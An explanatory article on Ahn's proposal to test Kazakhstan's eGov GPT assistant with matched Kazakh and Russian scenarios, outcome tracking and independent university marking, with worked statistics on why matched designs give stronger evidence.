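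Other countries could easily reuse a good test. Togo couldn't rely on eGov GPT's results in Kazakh, but it could have local French and Ewe speakers write scenarios and repeat the procedure in those languages.

### Ahn's proposal

Ahn argues that Kazakhstan should run such a test at home before taking eGov GPT abroad. He gives the example of a resident who has lost her identity card and asks, partly in Kazakh and partly in Russian, how to replace it. The assistant has to recognise which service she needs and guide her through it, or bring in a consultant if it can't.

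For each service that eGov GPT handles, native speakers would write the same realistic scenarios in Kazakh and in Russian. Several testers would then give each scenario to the assistant, both typed and spoken. They would also try requests that mix the two languages, with those results grouped separately. The testers would use test accounts, both in eGov Mobile and at terminals in some of the new offices.

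For each group, the testers would record whether the assistant chose the right service, guided the visitor correctly, and handed over to a consultant when it should have. They would check its performance against the official procedures. Ahn wants the testers to follow every request to its outcome, and wants the results to be public.

Existing figures aren't enough to answer these questions. The UN ranking and the usage counts don't measure whether eGov GPT gave people the service they needed. The 2025 tests of eGov AI come closer because they checked its answers. But the ITU slides, which give 84% for the Kazakh version and 86% for the general one, don't show that testers asked both versions the same questions, so the questions could have been harder in one language. A test of advice also can't catch mistakes in an application, such as the wrong child's name on the right form.

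It is a good idea to have native speakers write the scenarios, because translated questions tend to sound like official documents. A real visitor might type a Kazakh sentence with Russian letters and a Russian word for "certificate". Ahn's separate group would show how often eGov GPT interprets such requests correctly, which an average over all requests would hide.

The test would take fairly little staff time. Four scenarios for each of 50 services makes 200. If three testers each try all 200 on the assistant in two languages, both typed and spoken, that makes 2,400 trials, and the mixed requests would add 1,200. At five minutes each, the 3,600 trials would take 300 hours, or about two weeks for four people. Writing the scenarios and following up the applications would take longer, but a month of testing is a small effort compared with the ministry's plan to open an office with eGov GPT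 terminals in every region.

### Why the scenarios should match

Using the same scenarios in both languages makes the comparison much more useful. Suppose eGov GPT handled 200 typed scenarios, each tried once in each language, as follows.

| Result | Number of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 160 |
| Right only in Russian | 20 |
| Right only in Kazakh | 8 |
| Wrong in both languages | 12 |

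The assistant would score 90% in Russian (180 of 200) and 84% in Kazakh (168 of 200). Since 172 scenarios have the same result in both languages, the comparison depends on the other 28, of which 20 favour Russian and 8 favour Kazakh. If the assistant were equally good in both languages, each of the 28 would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen about 3.6% of the time. The split is therefore fairly good evidence of a real difference.

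If testers had instead used 200 unrelated questions in each language, a six-point gap would be weaker evidence, since a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Matched scenarios also help developers find the problem, because they can check what the 20 scenarios that failed only in Kazakh have in common. If 15 of them involve property documents, the developers can start with those.

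Repeating a scenario with three testers gives less than three times the evidence of a single test, because the assistant will often make the same mistake each time. The repeats still help by showing where its answers vary. A service that works for two visitors out of three needs fixing even if its average looks acceptable.

### Problems with the test

Following each request to its outcome is the best part of Ahn's proposal and the hardest to carry out. Replacing an identity card, for example, requires a real person with a real card. If testers send hundreds of invented applications to live systems, officials will waste time on them, and some of the invented data may end up in the state's registers. NITEC could avoid this by building a test copy of the registers with invented families. The test would then show whether the right agency received a correct application, but not whether the agency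 handled it well. To find that out, the ministry could ask a sample of real applicants a month later whether they got what they wanted.

Testers should count both the times the assistant fails to hand someone over to a consultant when it should and the times it hands someone over needlessly. If they counted only the failures, an assistant that sent everyone to a consultant would get a perfect score but be useless. Users of the eGov Mobile app have no consultant nearby, so the app needs to refer them to other help, such as a phone line.

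The official procedures are a reasonable answer key if they are clear and up to date. If two conflict, the testers would have to ask the agency which one applies. Asking would be worthwhile even without the test, because a citizen would face the same conflict.

The ministry shouldn't mark the test itself, because it runs the programme and has a target of 150 services to meet. Even honest staff would be tempted to give borderline answers the benefit of the doubt. A university could recruit the testers and have two people mark each trial separately. The university should publish all the results but keep some scenarios secret, so that the developers can't train the assistant on them.

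Testing each service with the same number of scenarios also gives a rare permit as much weight as a certificate that thousands of people request every day. The university should publish two scores, one that weights all services equally and one that weights them by use. If the second score were high and the first low, it would mean that most visitors get good service but people with unusual requests get poor service.

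### What an earlier comparison in Kazakh found

In 2023, Adilmetova, Nassyrov and colleagues used a similar design to test dietary advice from ChatGPT-4. Between May and August, they gave it 50 invented patient profiles in English, Russian and Kazakh. They rated the advice on a five-point scale for how personal, consistent and practical it was. ChatGPT-4 did moderately well in English and Russian, but they could not evaluate its answers in Kazakh.

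The model is long out of date, but we can still learn from the study's design. The researchers compared the languages with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which treats the groups as unrelated. Since every profile appeared in every language, comparing each profile's scores across languages would have made fuller use of the data.

Testers of eGov GPT also need to decide in advance how to score answers that nobody can rate. Suppose 40 of 200 Kazakh requests produce unusable answers, and the assistant gets 144 of the other 160 right. The score is 90% if the testers leave out the unusable answers and 72% if they count them as failures. The 72% figure is the right one to publish, because an unusable answer doesn't help a visitor get an identity card.
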